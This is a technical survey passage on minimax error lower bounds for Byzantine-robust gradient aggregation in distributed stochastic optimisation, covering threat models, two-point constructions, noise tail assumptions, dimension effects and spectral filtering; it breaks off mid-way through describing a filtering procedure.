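# Minimax lower bounds for Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation in distributed stochastic optimisation

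## Distributed training with faulty workers and the meaning of a minimax bound

Distributed training fits one machine-learning model using many computers. Each computer, or worker, takes some of the data and computes a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the error on that data. A central server combines the gradients and updates the model. Some workers may send wrong vectors, through a fault or on purpose, and research on Byzantine-robust aggregation studies how the server should combine what it receives in that case. A minimax lower bound is a level of error that every method must meet or exceed on at least one problem in a stated class.

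### One round, and one bad worker

Training tries to make an average loss Q(x) small, where x is the vector of the model's d parameters. The exact gradient ∇Q(x) takes a pass over all the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with an estimate from a few randomly drawn examples. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out one round of the distributed version with n workers:

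1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker.
2. Worker i draws examples and sends back a gradient estimate gᵢ whose expected value is ∇Q(xₜ).
3. The server turns the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule A and takes a step of size γ: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ·A(g₁, …, gₙ).

In ordinary training A is the plain average.

The running example has n = 60 workers, of which f = 5 are bad, so the corrupted fraction is δ = f/n = 1/12. Honest gradients have variance σ² = 1, which is the expected squared distance between one honest gradient and the true one, summed over all coordinates. With no bad workers, the average of 60 such gradients would have an expected squared error of 1/60, a typical distance of 0.13. A server that knew which five workers were bad and ignored them would do nearly as well, with an expected squared error of 1/55.

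The server does not know which workers are faulty, and a single faulty worker can make the average equal any vector it likes. Suppose there are 60 workers, the other 59 gradients average 0.5 in one coordinate, and the faulty worker wants the overall average to be −100. It sends 60 × (−100) − 59 × 0.5 = −6,029.5, which makes the average exactly −100. It can do the same in every coordinate. A worker that cannot see the other gradients could send −6,000 and still bring the average to about −99.5. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single worker has the same power against any linear combination with non-zero weights. The server would have to give the faulty worker a weight of zero, which requires knowing which worker it is.

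The literature on aggregation rules largely starts from that paper. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, credit it with the first rule that came with a resilience guarantee. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point to an earlier method, from 2014, by Feng and colleagues, which applies a median-type estimate in a single round. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the conference version of the same work, list software bugs, network asynchrony and biased local datasets as causes of faults, alongside deliberate attacks.

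### The Byzantine model

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, and the traitors among them "may do anything they wish". Lamport later explained that he used the story to draw attention to the problem. He had first made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

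The Byzantine generals problem is harder than distributed training with a trusted server, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so 60 generals can tolerate at most 19 traitors. In distributed training, one trusted server receives every vector and the workers don't have to agree with each other. The bad workers only need to be fewer than half of the total, which allows up to 29 out of 60.

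A Byzantine worker may send the server any vector, may know everything the honest workers send, and may collude with other Byzantine workers. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume that it also knows all the data in the system, the server's program and the server's random bits. Under that assumption, averaging a random subset of the gradients does not help, because the attackers know the subset in advance. A Byzantine worker may also send nothing, in which case the server in the model of Blanchard and colleagues replaces the missing vector with zero. The attackers cannot tamper with the server or alter what honest workers send.

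Collusion among bad workers matters as much as what they know. Blanchard and colleagues note that if the server returns the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, it tolerates one bad worker but not two. For example, suppose five of 60 workers are bad and the 55 honest gradients average 0 in some coordinate. Four bad workers send 14,750 and the fifth sends 1,000, which is the average of all 60 values. The vector closest to the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server returns 1,000.

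Variations of this model change what authors can prove. Most papers assume exactly f bad workers, or at most f. Yin and colleagues make the same assumption for their algorithms, but for their lower bound they make each worker Byzantine independently with probability δ, because the analysis is easier. In the running example, this gives five bad workers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and exactly five in only about 18% of draws. Yin and colleagues expect their bound to carry over to a fixed number of bad workers.

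Convergence guarantees depend on whether the set of faulty workers can change during training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, keep the set fixed, while Chen and colleagues let the attacker pick a new one every round. Karimireddy and colleagues show that when workers send fresh noisy gradients each round and the faulty set also changes each round, no method can converge to the optimum, because a worker's past behaviour doesn't indicate how it will behave now. Chen and colleagues prove convergence with changing sets, but their workers reuse a fixed store of data, and they guarantee convergence only to within an error that depends on how much data there is. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, let the set change in some rounds. Their method nearly keeps the fixed-set rate as long as the set changes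 in no more than about √T of the T rounds, which is on the order of 100 rounds in 10,000.

### Why honest gradients differ

Byzantine workers can do lasting damage only because the honest workers' gradients differ. If the 55 honest gradients were identical, the server could return the vector sent by 55 of the 60 workers and make no error. When they differ, a Byzantine worker can send a vector within their spread, and the server cannot distinguish it from an honest gradient using that round alone. Dorfman and colleagues call this a "hiding region". The spread has three sources.

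- Sampling noise. A worker holds a finite number m of examples, and even the gradient over all of them misses the true gradient by roughly 1/√m times the standard deviation for a single example. In the setting of Yin and colleagues workers draw their data once and reuse it, so further rounds do not average this error away.
- Small batches. To save time a worker usually computes its gradient on a random handful of examples. This noise is new in every round, so averaging over rounds reduces it, and so does a bigger batch. Averaging 100 independent gradients of variance 1 brings the variance down to 0.01.
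- Different local data. Phones or hospitals hold different kinds of records, so their true gradients differ, and no batch size removes the difference.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, treat batch noise separately from differences in data, which they bound using two constants, G and B. The mean squared deviation of the honest workers' true gradients from their overall gradient is at most G² plus B² times the squared norm of that overall gradient. G covers disagreement that persists at the optimum, while B covers disagreement that fades as the overall gradient goes to zero, as it does when the local losses differ but share a minimiser. Both are zero in the running example unless stated otherwise.

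### Minimax risk

Yin and colleagues mention a rule that always outputs zero, whatever the workers send. No attacker can affect it, and on a problem whose true gradient happens to be zero it is perfect. On a problem whose gradient has length 100, its squared error is 10,000. So there can be no useful floor that holds for every method on every problem, and the natural way out is to judge each method by its worst problem. For the estimate of a single gradient, the minimax risk is

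R* = inf_A sup_(P, b) E‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ∇Q(x)‖²

For a given method A, an opponent picks the problem P, which is the distribution of the honest gradients, from a stated class, and also picks the Byzantine vectors b. The supremum (sup) is the largest expected squared error the opponent can force. The infimum (inf) is the smallest such value over all the methods considered. For a whole training run, the formula is the same except that the error of the final model replaces the error of one gradient.

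A lower bound on R* means that every method has at least that much error on some problem in the class, though not necessarily on the problem at hand. In the running example, suppose the five Byzantine workers send zeros. The server then has 55 informative gradients, and when the noise is Gaussian, no estimate of a mean from 55 samples has a worst-case expected squared error below 1/55. So R* ≥ 1/55, or about 0.018.

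That bound is correct, but so is zero, and we have not yet shown that ours is close to R*. It ignores everything the five faulty workers could gain by choosing their lies well. To judge it, we need an upper bound, which is the error that some particular method guarantees on every problem in the same class. R* lies between the two bounds. If they agree up to a constant factor, the lower bound is tight and the method is order-optimal. If they do not, either the proof or the method is weak, and we cannot tell which from the gap alone.

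Claims of tightness in this literature deserve some suspicion. Earlier work had called its analysis of Krum, the rule from the 2017 paper, tight. Bareilles and colleagues re-examined Krum's robustness coefficient κ, the smallest number such that a rule's squared distance from the honest average never exceeds κ times the honest vectors' mean squared spread. For 60 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the older results put Krum's κ between 0.1 and 6.6. The new results put it between about 1.1 and 6.4, so the upper bound is still nearly six times the lower bound.

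In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) call their lower bounds tight only after building methods that match them up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex problems (those whose loss curves upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction), the match also requires treating L/μ as a constant, where L is the smoothness constant, a cap on how fast the gradient can change. The error that remains in their upper bound is larger than the one in their lower bound by a factor of √(L/μ), which is 10 when L/μ = 100.

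### What to fix before comparing two bounds

The class of problems begins with an assumption on the noise. Write g for an honest gradient. From weakest to strongest, the usual assumptions are:

- Bounded variance: E‖g − ∇Q‖² ≤ σ², with no further condition on the tails.
- Sub-exponential: in each coordinate the deviation z satisfies E exp(λz) ≤ exp(v²λ²/2) whenever |λ| < 1/v, for some constant v. Yin and colleagues need this for one of their two rules.
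- Sub-Gaussian: the same inequality for every λ, so the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.
- Bounded almost surely: ‖g − ∇Q‖ ≤ V with probability 1. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume this, and so do Dorfman and colleagues when identities change. Karimireddy and colleagues object that it rules out even Gaussian noise.

Up to constants, each class of noise distributions contains the next. A lower bound proved for a narrow class therefore holds for the wider ones, while an upper bound carries over only from a wider class to a narrower one. For example, a lower bound for noise with bounded variance need not apply when the noise is known to be Gaussian.

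The two classes differ greatly in how often honest gradients can lie far from the mean. In one dimension, a variance of 1 allows one honest gradient in a hundred to lie ten units from the mean. Among 55 honest workers, at least one would then do so in about 42% of rounds, so a server that discarded every such value could lose real information. Under Gaussian noise of the same variance, the probability for any one worker is around 10⁻²³, and the server can safely discard such values. The choice of class also changes the power of δ in the lower bound.

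The definition of σ² also needs checking. Blanchard and colleagues write the total variance as dσ², where d is the number of parameters, so their σ² is the average variance per coordinate. With a million parameters, it is a million times smaller than a σ² that denotes the total variance.

Some bounds also apply to the error and others to its square. If a lower bound is of order δ and δ = 1/12, an error of that order is about 0.08, but a squared error of that order means an error of about 0.29. Other bounds apply to the gap between the final loss and the best possible loss, or to the size of the gradient at the final point. For strongly convex losses, one can convert between these using factors that depend on L and μ. For example, a squared gradient norm of 0.1 guarantees a loss gap of at most 0.1/(2μ), which is 5 when μ = 0.01.

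Some authors instead bound the number of samples needed to reach a given error. Alistarh and colleagues prove that reaching a loss gap of ε takes at least on the order of δ²/(με) + 1/(nμε) samples per worker. Yin and colleagues, in the symbols used here, prove a lower bound of order δ/√m + 1/√(nm) on the distance to the best parameters. The loss gap is at least μ/2 times the squared distance, and setting ε to that value, with μ held constant, and solving for the distance gives the bound of Yin and colleagues. Alistarh and colleagues describe the two results as essentially the same.

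Finally, a minimax bound depends on the class of methods it covers, which is the easiest part to overlook. Yin and colleagues' lower bound covers any algorithm, however much it communicates. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a higher lower bound, but only for permutation-invariant methods, whose output stays the same if the workers' labels are reshuffled separately in each round. These include every method that uses only the current round's vectors. A method that tracks workers over time is not permutation-invariant and can achieve an error below that bound. Ruan and colleagues find the same split in robust SGD. Batch noise leaves an unavoidable error when workers send raw gradients, but that error vanishes as training goes on if each worker sends a running average of its own gradients (momentum).

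In Shi and colleagues' lower bound, the opponent also picks the aggregation rule, from all the rules that meet a given robustness coefficient κ, whereas in Alistarh and colleagues' bound the designer picks it. Shi and colleagues' bound therefore limits what anyone can guarantee from κ alone, and a particular rule with the same κ may do better.

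## Finding the smallest possible error for one average

The simplest version of the problem is one round of training for a model with a single parameter. Each honest worker sends one number, the true gradient μ plus noise of variance σ², and the server may use any method to estimate μ from the n numbers it receives. To prove a lower bound, it is enough to find two situations that have different values of μ but give the server the same data. This is called Le Cam's two-point method.

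### Two cases the server cannot tell apart

Let the honest numbers follow a distribution P, which is either P₁ with mean μ₁ or P₂ with mean μ₂. As Yin and colleagues do for their lower bound, suppose that each worker is Byzantine independently with probability δ, and that a Byzantine worker draws its number from a distribution Q that the attacker chooses. Each number that reaches the server then follows the mixture (1 − δ)P + δQ. This model comes from a 1964 paper by Peter Huber. Huber also proposed an estimator for it and proved that the estimator is minimax optimal, as Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) recount in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*.

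If the attacker can choose Q₁ and Q₂ so that the two mixtures are equal, the data say nothing about which case holds, however many workers there are. For any answer x,

(x − μ₁)² + (x − μ₂)² ≥ ½(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

so in at least one of the two cases the expected squared error is at least a quarter of the squared gap between the means. That corresponds to an error of half the gap.

Whether the attacker can do this depends on the total variation distance t between P₁ and P₂, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The symbols p₁ and p₂ denote the densities of P₁ and P₂.

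1. The area under both curves at once is 1 − t. Where p₁ is the higher curve it has an excess of area t, and p₂ has an excess of the same area elsewhere.
2. In case 1 the Byzantine workers draw from p₂'s excess, scaled up to total probability 1. In case 2 they draw from p₁'s excess.
3. Honest workers make up a share 1 − δ of the data, so the missing excess amounts to (1 − δ)t. The Byzantine workers supply δ. If the two are equal, the server receives data with density (1 − δ)·max(p₁, p₂) in both cases.

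The trick therefore works when t = δ/(1 − δ). If t is smaller, the attacker needs only some of its workers and lets the others behave honestly. If t is larger, the trick cannot work, because equal mixtures would require (1 − δ)(P₁ − P₂) = δ(Q₂ − Q₁). The left-hand side has total variation (1 − δ)t, which exceeds δ, while the right-hand side has total variation at most δ. In the running example the threshold is 5/55, or 1/11.

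*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives this construction for any pair of distributions at that distance. Chen, Gao and Ren use it to prove in general that no estimator's worst-case error can be of smaller order than the largest possible gap between two parameters whose distributions lie within δ/(1 − δ) of each other. Donoho and Liu had earlier named this gap the modulus of continuity. The lower bound then depends on how far apart two honest means can be when their distributions differ by at most 1/11.

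### Gaussian noise

Two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means Δ apart have total variation distance 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting this equal to 1/11 gives Φ(Δ/2σ) = 6/11, so Δ/2σ = 0.114. The two means are then 0.228σ apart, and the error is at least half that, 0.114σ. For small δ the error is about √(π/2)·δσ, or 1.25δσ. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* states the bound in this form.

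The ordinary median reaches this floor when there are many workers. Suppose all the bad workers send enormous positive numbers. In the running example's proportions, 55 of every 60 numbers are honest. The 30 numbers below the median are all honest, so 30/55 of the honest numbers fall below it. This is again 6/11, so the median is 0.114σ above μ.

The lower bound on the error roughly doubles if the attacker chooses its five workers after seeing all sixty gradients, because it can then delete honest gradients as well as add false ones. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) studies this stronger attacker, for which the threshold on total variation is about 2δ instead of δ/(1 − δ). In the running example, the threshold is 1/6 and the error is at least 0.21σ. A Byzantine worker cannot erase what honest workers send, so the smaller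 bound applies unless the attacker can choose which workers to corrupt in each round.

### Noise with bounded variance

Now suppose the server knows only that the honest noise has variance at most σ². In case 1 an honest worker sends +a with probability 1/11 and 0 otherwise. In case 2 it sends −a with probability 1/11 and 0 otherwise. The total variation distance between these distributions is 1/11, so the attacker can make the two cases look identical to the server by having its workers send −a in case 1 and +a in case 2.

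The variance is a² × (1/11) × (10/11), and setting it to σ² gives a = 3.48σ. On average the server receives 50 zeros, five copies of +3.48σ and five of −3.48σ. One of the two small groups is honest, and nothing in the data shows which. The true mean is either +0.316σ or −0.316σ, the best answer is 0, and the squared error is 0.1σ². For general n and f the same calculation gives

worst-case expected squared error ≥ δ/(1 − 2δ) · σ² = f/(n − 2f) · σ².

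That is nearly eight times the squared error of 0.013σ² for Gaussian noise. The error itself now scales with √δ instead of δ.

No other pair of distributions with this variance and overlap has means farther apart. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) compares two means, μ₁ and μ₂, through the region where their distributions overlap, which here has probability 1 − t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average value within the overlap is at most σ√(t/(1 − t)) from each mean. The means are therefore at most 2σ√(t/(1 − t)) apart. For t = 1/11 this bound is 0.632σ, which equals the gap in the example.

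This also gives a matching upper bound when there are very many workers. The server lists every honest distribution of variance at most σ² that could have produced the data. Their means lie in an interval no longer than 0.632σ, and the server returns the midpoint, so the error is at most 0.316σ. The procedure is impractical as written, but it proves that the smallest possible error is exactly 0.316σ.

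### Why the tails decide the power of δ

Clipping shows where the two powers come from. Suppose the server already knows roughly where μ is, and pulls any number further than τ from that point back to distance τ. The bad workers can shift the average by at most about δτ. If the honest numbers are all within τ of that point, clipping adds no other error, and the total is proportional to δ. Karimireddy and colleagues sketch this case to explain why clipping works.

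Honest noise with bounded variance has no such limit. Values beyond τ can contribute up to σ²/τ to the mean, which clipping may remove. Raising τ reduces this loss but lets the bad workers shift the average further. The total, δτ + σ²/τ, is smallest at τ = σ/√δ, where it equals 2√δ·σ. With 5 bad workers out of 60, this threshold is 3.46σ, close to the rare honest values in the example above. Karimireddy and colleagues also let their clipping radius grow as 1/√δ.

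The same trade-off works for noise with a bounded k-th moment, meaning a limit on E|z|ᵏ, where z is the deviation from the mean. Values beyond τ can then contribute only about σᵏ/τᵏ⁻¹. The best threshold is σδ^(−1/k), and the error is of order

δ^(1 − 1/k) · σ.

*Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) gives the lower bound with two distributions that are at most δ apart in total variation and have bounded moments up to order k, but whose means differ by √k·δ^(1 − 1/k). The exponent of δ is 1/2 for k = 2 and 3/4 for k = 4, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The 2024 sum-of-squares paper proves an upper bound of the same order as this lower bound when δ is well below 1/2. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) also gives a finite-sample upper bound with this power of δ.

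The factor √k is there because these papers let the k-th moment grow with k about as fast as a Gaussian's does. As a result, assuming more bounded moments helps only until k reaches about 2·ln(1/δ), which is 5 in the running example. At that point the bound is of order δ√(ln(1/δ))·σ, and further moments do not bring it down to δσ. A server that knows only that the noise is sub-Gaussian therefore has a higher minimum error than one that knows it is exactly Gaussian, because the second server can use the shape of the middle of the distribution, as the median does, as well as the thinness of the tails.

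The table gives the error that no method can avoid, ignoring sampling noise. The Gaussian and bounded-variance figures are exact for very many workers. The two middle rows use the same kind of example as before, with honest values at 0 and ±a and a as large as the assumption permits, so the true minimum errors there may be somewhat higher.

| Known about the honest noise | Order of the floor | 5 bad in 60 | 1 bad in 1,000 |
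|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly Gaussian, variance σ² | δσ | 0.114σ | 0.0013σ |
| Sub-Gaussian with v = σ | δ√(ln(1/δ))·σ | 0.216σ | 0.0037σ |
| Variance at most σ², fourth moment at most 3σ⁴ | δ^(3/4)·σ | 0.240σ | 0.0074σ |
| Variance at most σ² | √δ·σ | 0.316σ | 0.032σ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of less than three at 5 in 60, which someone could reasonably ignore, but by a factor of 25 at 1 in 1,000.

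The server can't settle this from the data either. In the bounded-variance example, a server that assumed Gaussian noise would treat all ten values at ±3.48σ as attacks, discard them, and answer 0. Under that assumption the expected error would be about 0.114σ, but the actual error would be 0.316σ.

### A fixed number of bad workers

Huber's model makes the number of bad workers random. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound for a fixed number, adapting standard results from robust statistics and citing Lai, Rao and Vempala's 2016 paper *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. They show that any rule that combines a single set of n vectors has, in the worst case, an expected squared distance from the true mean of at least δρ², where ρ² is an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. For independent draws of variance σ², the expected squared distance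 between two honest vectors is 2σ².

The proof again uses two cases.

1. All 60 workers are honest. Each sends ρ/√δ with probability δ/2, and 0 otherwise.
2. The honest workers all send 0, with no noise at all. The bad workers send ρ/√δ often enough to reproduce the pattern of case 1.

The bad workers can do this whenever case 1 would have produced at most f non-zero values. It produces f/2 on average. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its mean, so the attack succeeds at least half the time. With 60 workers, 5 of them bad, it succeeds 96% of the time. When it succeeds, the server cannot tell the two cases apart, although their true means differ by ½√δ·ρ.

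The constant in the theorem is too large. The squared gap between the means is δρ²/4, so a server that always output 0 would have a squared error of at most δρ²/4 in both cases. The proof establishes only a lower bound of order δρ².

A symmetric attack gives a better constant. In the earlier example, where honest workers send 0 or ±3.48σ, the five bad workers see what the honest ones send and match each large value with one of the opposite sign. Any bad workers left over send 0. They can do this whenever no more than five of the 55 honest workers drew the large value, which happens in 62% of rounds. In those rounds the data look the same whether μ is +0.316σ or −0.316σ, provided the server doesn't know which workers are bad. The worst-case expected squared error is therefore at least 0.62 × 0.1σ², or about 0.06σ².

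Fixing the number of bad values at five therefore lowers the lower bound from 0.1σ² to 0.06σ² but doesn't change its order. Measuring the error from the average of the 55 honest numbers instead of from μ removes even this loss. Suppose 50 honest values are at 0, the other five are at +a, and the five bad values are at −a. The server receives the same 60 numbers if the honest and bad values at ±a are swapped, so no rule can have a robustness coefficient κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.1 here.

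### Adding the sampling error

Even with no bad workers, an average of n numbers misses μ by about σ/√n. A floor from corruption and a floor from sampling both hold at once, so the combined floor is at least the larger of the two, and the larger of two numbers is always at least half their sum. For Gaussian noise in one dimension, Chen, Gao and Ren prove that the smallest achievable squared error is of order

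max(1/n, δ²) · σ²,

and the median attains it, up to a constant, for corrupted fractions below 1/5.

The two terms are equal when f is about √n. Up to that number, bad workers do not change the order of the error. The running example, with five bad workers, is just below this point. Sampling contributes σ²/55, or 0.018σ², and corruption contributes 0.013σ². With a sixth bad worker, corruption becomes the larger term, at 0.0195σ² against 0.0185σ² for sampling.

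Under bounded variance, even one bad worker can add about as much error as sampling does. With one bad worker in 60, the corruption floor is σ²/58, while the sampling error of the 59 honest workers is σ²/59. With five bad workers, corruption contributes 0.1σ², between five and six times the sampling term. Noise with k bounded moments falls between this case and the previous one, and the corruption term exceeds the sampling term once the number of bad workers, f, exceeds about n^((k − 2)/(2(k − 1))). With four moments, that threshold is the cube root of n, or roughly four workers out of 60.

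Adding workers reduces only the sampling term. With 6,000 workers, 500 of them bad, the sampling error drops to 0.00018σ², but the corruption floor stays at 0.013σ² or 0.1σ² depending on the noise. Lowering the floor requires reducing either the corrupted fraction or the variance of each worker's gradient. The bound of Yin and colleagues, of order δ/√m + 1/√(nm), has the same two terms, with each worker's noise reduced by averaging m examples.

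Corruption also slightly increases the sampling term. Peng and Neykov prove that the smallest possible expected squared error in estimating μ from n numbers, f of them corrupted, is at least half the smallest possible error with n − 2f clean numbers. In their proof, the attacker cancels out f honest workers. Suppose that μ is drawn at random from a known distribution.

1. The attacker sets aside f of the honest numbers and looks at the remaining n − 2f.
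2. From those it works out the probability of each possible value of μ, and draws a decoy value μ′ accordingly.
3. Its f workers send numbers that honest workers would have sent if μ′ were the truth.

Of the server's n numbers, n − 2f are equally compatible with μ and μ′, f point to μ, and f point to μ′. By construction, μ and μ′ are equally likely to be the true value. The server does no better than someone who saw only the first group, except for the factor of one half.

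In the running example, this leaves 50 useful gradients out of 60. The factor of one half makes the resulting bound, 0.01σ², weaker than the 0.018σ² that comes from counting the 55 honest workers. The argument becomes useful when f approaches n/2. With 29 bad workers, only two useful gradients remain, and the bound is 0.25σ².

### Half the workers

At δ = 1/2, the threshold δ/(1 − δ) reaches 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions. From there on, the attacker can make any two honest distributions indistinguishable, however far apart their means are. Suppose 30 workers send 0 and 30 send 1,000,000. Even if the server knows that the honest workers have no noise, either group could be the honest one. Karimireddy and colleagues use this example to show that the error is unbounded. The breakdown point is therefore 1/2, whatever the noise and however much computing power the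 server has.

The error grows long before that. These are the corruption floors for 60 workers, calculated as above with δ = f/60.

| Bad workers | Gaussian noise | Bounded variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.114σ | 0.316σ |
| 20 | 0.674σ | 1.00σ |
| 29 | 1.85σ | 3.81σ |
| 30 | unbounded | unbounded |

If more than 20 of the 60 workers are bad and only the variance is known, the smallest error any method can guarantee exceeds σ, the typical error of a single honest gradient. A server with one trusted worker would do better to use that worker's gradient and ignore the other 59. Saying that a method "tolerates" 29 bad workers out of 60 means only that its error is finite.

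How fast the error grows as δ approaches 1/2 again depends on the tails. Near that limit, the attacker can make two distributions indistinguishable even if they barely overlap. Normal distributions that barely overlap still have means only a few σ apart, because their tails are so thin. Peng and Neykov show that the corruption part of the squared error is of order σ²δ²·ln(e/(1 − 2δ)) for all δ < 1/2, so the error grows only as the square root of a logarithm. Distributions with heavier tails can barely overlap and have means much farther apart. With k bounded moments, according to the 2024 sum-of-squares paper, the error grows as (1 − 2δ)^(−1/k), which is 1/√(1 − 2δ) for bounded variance.

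Peng and Neykov trace the formal notion of a breakdown point to Hampel in 1971, and the value 1/2 for estimating a location to Bickel and colleagues in 1982. The classical definition applies to a single estimator, which may fail at a much lower level of corruption than the level at which failure is unavoidable. The plain average fails with one bad worker. Chen, Gao and Ren note that Tukey's median, an extension of the median to several dimensions, has a highest breakdown point of 1/3.

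The unbounded error at one half also assumes that μ could be anything. If the server knows that μ lies in an interval of width D, it can answer with any point in that interval and be wrong by at most D. Peng and Neykov's formula includes this cap. Without such knowledge, one has to change the problem, as in list-decodable learning, where the server returns several candidates, at least one of which should be close to μ. This remains possible when most of the workers are bad.

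## Accounting for the dimension of the gradient

A gradient has d coordinates, and its noise can be stronger in some directions than in others, so a single variance no longer describes it. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of one honest gradient. Its trace is σ², the total variance used so far, and its largest eigenvalue, s², is the variance in the direction where the noise is strongest. The value of s² is σ² if all the noise lies along one line, and σ²/d if the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction). The ratio r = σ²/s², known as the stable rank, lies between 1 and d and can be thought of as the effective number of noisy directions.

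### Two variances, two terms

The one-dimensional attack still works in d dimensions. The attacker picks the noisiest direction and puts the whole gap between its two cases there, so the corruption term depends on s. The sampling term depends on σ, because an average of n vectors misses the truth a little in every direction and the squared misses add up. For noise with bounded covariance, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is of order

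σ/√n + √δ·s,

and for isotropic Gaussian noise it is of order

√(d/n)·s + δ·s.

The first terms agree because σ = √d·s when the noise is isotropic. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020) proves that a polynomial-time method reaches the first rate for any n and d, provided δ is below some small constant that the paper does not compute. Yin and colleagues prove the lower bound for the second rate. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes an estimator that attains this bound but takes time exponential in d.

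The table gives lower bounds on the squared error for 60 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, with a total variance of 1. The corruption columns are the one-dimensional figures multiplied by s².

| Shape of the noise | s² | Corruption, bounded variance | Corruption, Gaussian | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 1 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 10 equal directions | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.018 |
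| 1,000,000 equal directions | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.018 |

Under bounded variance, the error from corruption exceeds the sampling error only when the stable rank is below about 5.5. In general, this threshold is close to f, the number of Byzantine workers.

A server that knows σ² but not s² has to allow for the first row, where the dimension has no effect. This is why the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues contains no d. It also explains some apparent disagreements about whether a rule is "dimension-free". *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses Bulyan, a 2018 rule whose inventors described it as removing a factor of √d from the error of Krum. Bulyan's analysis assumes that two honest gradients lie within a constant distance of each other on average, while Krum's lets that distance grow as √d. Under the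 same assumption, the two rules have errors of the same order.

### Why medians lose a factor of √d

Suppose the noise is isotropic Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate, and the server uses the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. The five Byzantine workers all send the true gradient plus 1 in every coordinate. Their vectors are at distance √d from the true gradient, which is also the typical distance of an honest vector, so a check on length does not detect them. But in every coordinate the Byzantine values are above the median and push it up by 0.114, as in one dimension. With very many workers, the total error is 0.114√d, which for a million parameters is 114, compared with a lower bound of 0.114.

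The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all received vectors, treats each vector as a whole, but its error also grows as √d. Each received vector pulls the estimate towards itself with the same unit force, however far away it is. If the five bad vectors lie in one direction, they pull with a total force of 5. The honest vectors are about √d from the true gradient, mostly in directions perpendicular to that pull, so when the estimate has moved a distance t, each of them pulls it back with a force of only about t/√(d + t²). The forces balance when 55·t/√(d + t²) = 5, which gives t ≈ 0.091√d.

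When the server knows only that the covariance is bounded, the loss is of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound of order √(δd)·s on the error of the coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean (which drops the extreme values in each coordinate before averaging) and the geometric median. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) makes the same comparison, with a factor of √d for coordinate-wise rules and no such factor for filtering. Since √d·s = σ for isotropic noise, the error that corruption causes under these rules depends on the total variance, whereas the minimax lower bound depends only on the variance in the worst direction. The loss is therefore a factor of √r for noise of stable rank r, and reaches √d only when the noise is isotropic.

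### Spectral filtering

Checking vectors one at a time cannot fix this, because each bad vector may look ordinary. Diakonikolas and Kane observe that the server needs to catch only the bad vectors that move the average, and these must push in a common direction. Suppose a fraction δ of the vectors shifts the average by t along some direction. Those vectors must lie t/δ away on average, which adds at least about t²/δ to the variance in that direction. With δ = 1/12, a shift of one unit requires bad vectors 12 units out, and these add about 12 to a variance that should be about 1. The server can find the direction by computing the top eigenvector of the received vectors' covariance matrix.

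This reasoning needs the honest vectors to be well behaved, and the stability condition makes that precise. Measure distances in units of s. A set of honest vectors is (δ, η)-stable if, after anyone discards any fraction δ of it, two things hold along every direction:

- the average of the rest is within η of the true mean;
- the variance of the rest, taken around the true mean, is within η²/δ of 1.

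For isotropic sub-Gaussian noise, about d/δ² vectors are enough for η to be of order δ√(ln(1/δ)). For noise with only bounded covariance, about d/δ vectors (up to logarithmic factors) are enough for η to be of order √δ, after some adjustment for directions with variance below 1.

Diakonikolas and Kane then prove that if the honest vectors are stable and the covariance of all the vectors the server received has no eigenvalue above 1 + λ, the plain average is within order η + √(δλ) of the true mean. The proof splits the covariance into a part from the honest vectors, a part from the bad ones, and a part equal to δ(1 − δ) times the squared gap between their two averages. Stability keeps the honest part near 1, so the gap must be small when λ is small, and the bad vectors move the overall average by only δ times the gap. The server can therefore accept any bad vectors that remain when the covariance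 passes this test.

Filtering repeats the test until the data pass it. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, the server does the following:

1. Give each of the n vectors the weight 1/n.
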